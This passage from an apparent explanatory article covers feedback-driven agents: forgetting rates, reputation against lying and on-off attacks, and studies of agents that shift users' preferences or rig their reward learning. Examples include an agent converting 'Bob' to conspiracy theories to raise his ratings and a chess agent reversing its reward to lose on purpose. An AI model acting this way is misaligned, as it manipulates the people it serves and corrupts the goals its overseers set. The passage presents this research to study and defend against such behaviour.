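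The agent also has to keep trying actions it has rejected. If A stays at 0.8 but B rises to 0.9, an agent that always does A won't find out, because it gets no reports on B. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of exploration works well both when preferences are stable and when they shift. Their system therefore explores more when its predictions for a user start to fail. It could still miss the rise in B, because its predictions for A would remain accurate.

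### How fast to forget

The usual remedy is to let old records fade. In each round, the developers keep a fraction λ of the old estimate and take the rest from the latest report. After *k* rounds of new reports, the estimate for A is

$$0.3 + 0.5\lambda^k$$

If trust fades in the same way, a liar who has lost all trust and then behaves well regains a share 1 − λ^*k* of full trust after *k* rounds. The table also gives the number of equally weighted reports whose mean would be as steady as the fading estimate.

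| λ | Rounds until the agent switches to B | Rounds until the liar regains 90% of full trust | Equivalent number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 22 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 230 | 199 |

An agent that forgets quickly adapts to the change sooner, but it also clears the liar's record sooner, and noise moves its estimate more. Apart from rounding, the liar always waits about 2.5 times as long to be cleared as the agent takes to switch, so no single value of λ speeds up the switch without also shortening the liar's wait. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* calls the choice of such a discount a fundamental trade-off, with slower tracking of changed behaviour on one side.

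Developers can let different records fade at different rates. A record of whether someone reported facts correctly can fade slowly because it doesn't go out of date when tastes change, but a record of how well someone's taste matched other people's should fade faster.

Even in a factual record, old reports must eventually count for less, because a reporter can build up a good record and then exploit it to lie (an on-off attack). *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) combines a forgetting factor with a circuit-breaker against this attack. In its test without forgetting, a reporter's trust reached about 0.82 after five good tasks. With the defence, the circuit-breaker tripped at the sixth task and trust recovered only slowly. This penalises reporters who turn to lying, but if the record measures taste, it penalises people who are among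 the first to change their minds just as heavily.

Letting honest workers' reputation rise also helps. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013) simulated nine workers, five of whom turned malicious in round 500. The system took longer to recover under a rule that never let reputation rise, because the reputation of the five first had to fall below that of the other four. It recovered sooner under a rule that also raised the reputation of the four, but needed far more audits during the change.

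Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy make forgetting less harmful by limiting what the agent forgets. If a user who liked short, formal answers starts to want long ones, the agent should lower its confidence in what it has learned about length but not about formality.

1. The system keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. After each report, the new average is 30% of the old one plus 70% of the latest error.
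2. If an error is larger than that average, the system becomes less certain about answers with similar features, in proportion to the square of the error. It remains as certain as before about unrelated features.
3. It chooses the answer with the highest predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for users with a high average error.

They tested this by making some users' preferences flip. When preferences were stable, the system did about as well as one that always picked the answer with the best prediction. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than that system and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

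However, all the reports in this test were honest. Suppose the system expects a score of 0.8, its average error for the user is 0.05 and the user reports 0.3. The average error jumps to 0.365, which makes the bonus for uncertainty about seven times as large. A single false report from a stolen account would have the same effect. This system treats a surprising report as evidence that the user has changed, while a trust rule treats it as evidence that the reporter is unreliable, and the report alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

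Fresh reports from other people can show whether A has really become worse. Developers could pick five verified users at random and ask them to score A. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of five scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 would be obvious. Two liars couldn't produce that drop, because they can't choose whom the developers ask.

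### Wants that the agent changes

A fresh sample doesn't settle the matter if the agent caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies this case with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change both the world and the person:

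$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the agent's action. Each state of mind has its own reward function *R*_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. If no policy is best for every version that the agent could bring about, the problem is normatively ambiguous.

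In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values doing nothing at 10 per step and conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who values more conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a total of 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent that maximizes the sum of Bob's reports as they arrive will therefore convert him, even though he never lies.

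Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that could guide the agent. The table applies each of them to three steps with Bob.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best plan for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Convert him (100 against 30) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Convert him (300 against 30) | Ignores all his earlier objections |
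| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing (30 against −300) | Locks in his early views, good or bad |
| Natural shifts | Bob's at each step if the agent had done nothing | Do nothing (30 against −300) | Gives up on improving his views beyond where they would have gone anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the agent may not alter how his views develop | Do nothing | Forbids helpful influence too |
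| Myopic reward | Bob's at present, counting one step only | Do nothing (10 against −100) | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could come about | Do nothing | One version's objection can block any action |

Under ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), a policy qualifies only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among qualifying policies, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

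Six of the eight objectives can avoid influencing Bob, but they have problems in other cases. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is too tired to exercise and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, any objective that stops the agent from leading Bob to conspiracy theories also stops it from nudging Diana to exercise. Many people would want the agent to treat the two differently, for reasons the numbers don't capture.

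Looking only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. For example, a myopic agent chooses clickbait because it gives users more pleasure now, even though it makes them lose faith in later recommendations. Looking far ahead can also favour influence, because the agent has time to make up for any reward it loses at first. Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens with real-time reward, given a long enough horizon, in a simple class of cases where a person changes once and for good and is easier to satisfy afterwards.

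Standard RLHF is comparable to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Engagement-driven recommender systems are closer to real-time reward. Decoupled approval doesn't solve this problem of influence either, because it needs a supervisor whose uninfluenced approval is the right standard.

### Learning processes that the agent can rig

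*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines the same problem from the agent's side. The agent learns what to value from its whole history of actions and observations, while already acting on what it has learned. The paper defines two conditions for such a learning process.

- It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the reward function that it expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen.
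- It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

One example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1.

| What the child knows | Type of process |
|---|---|
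| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable, because the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable, because the odds are the same but the choice of parent can change the answer |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals the answer |

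A chatbot that can choose when or whom to ask for a rating is in a similar position to the child in the top row. Suppose that asking the mother also lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 that a doctor earns. Asking the father would have been better for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste under some relabeling of its reward functions.

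An agent can still manipulate its reward when the learning process is unriggable. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns points for losing. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

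In a grid version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew this. An agent with the ordinary learning process avoided asking them, so the process never settled on a career, and the agent went for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 under its own learning process, but its true reward was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and got a reward of 0.9.

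Armstrong and colleagues build such an agent by giving it a counterfactual reward, like the one in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent pursues the goal people would have set if it had never been switched on, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

This approach reduces flexibility. A learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone. The agent may also miss honest second thoughts, because users who discover that they dislike A only after the agent has done it would not have discovered this if the agent had stayed off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead recommends updating the reward continually as the agent interacts with its designer, because a reward fixed in advance is clearly not the best available. Such updates can correct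 the designers' mistakes, but they also give the agent a way to influence its own goal.

### What developers can still check

Some checks don't need a fixed objective. The table compares them with the defences that combine or weight reports.

| Defence | People differ | Wants change by themselves | The agent changes wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or majority | Overrules the minority | Follows once most reports are new | Follows once the agent has persuaded most people |
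| Weights from agreement | Silence honest minorities | Silence the first to change | Silence those who resist |
| Checks on facts | Work for facts, not tastes | Work while the facts stay the same | Catch deception, not new tastes |
| One person per identity | Works | Works | Works, but the agent may have influenced real people |
| Comparison with people who don't use the agent | Shows the effect on each group | Separates the agent's effect from other changes | Measures the change, but can't judge it |

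When tastes change, many independent people start to send similar new reports at about the same time, and so do fake accounts under one owner. A rule that penalises similar reports would therefore also penalise people who report a real change. Checks on whether reporters are independent avoid this problem if they use evidence about the accounts, such as who paid for them.

Developers can also test whether the agent has altered the reporters. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how people's reward functions develop with the agent and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A randomised trial can estimate that difference. Suppose 100 people use the agent for six months and 100 others don't, and B's average score is then 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.06, so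 the agent almost certainly changed people's scores. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a trial of this kind from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

Such a trial works only if the people without the agent aren't influenced through friends who use it. It also can't show whether B should count as 0.5 or 0.9, because the agent may have misled people about B or helped them appreciate it. Checking the agent's factual claims can expose some deception, but two people who know all the same facts can still value B differently.

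### Whose preferences should count

On one view, the preferences people had before the agent influenced them should have authority, because the agent then has less to gain by changing their minds. This view also fits cases where people deliberately bind themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, her earlier instruction seems to deserve some respect.

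The objection is that early preferences can be bad. If a therapy chatbot learns its goal from a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. Collecting new reports periodically doesn't necessarily help, because a person the agent has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay in it. Pursuing an early preference can even destroy that preference. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that follows his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

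Another view is that the agent should follow what people would want on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This would let the agent help people correct their mistakes. But nobody can reach that ideal state and report what they want, so developers can't check an estimate of it. They can't reliably infer it from ordinary behaviour either, because the same choices can come from different mixtures of preference and bias.

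Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and that ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. They sketch an alternative in which the agent maximises an estimate of people's well-being within limits. One limit is on how much a person's short-term wants may conflict with their long-term values. Another is on how far the person, looking back from their final state of mind, would reject what happened.

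That second limit wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up glad that the agent converted him. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how far an agent may shift people's preferences and beliefs, which could protect him. But a restriction strict enough to keep Bob away from conspiracy theories might also stop the therapy chatbot from helping its patient.
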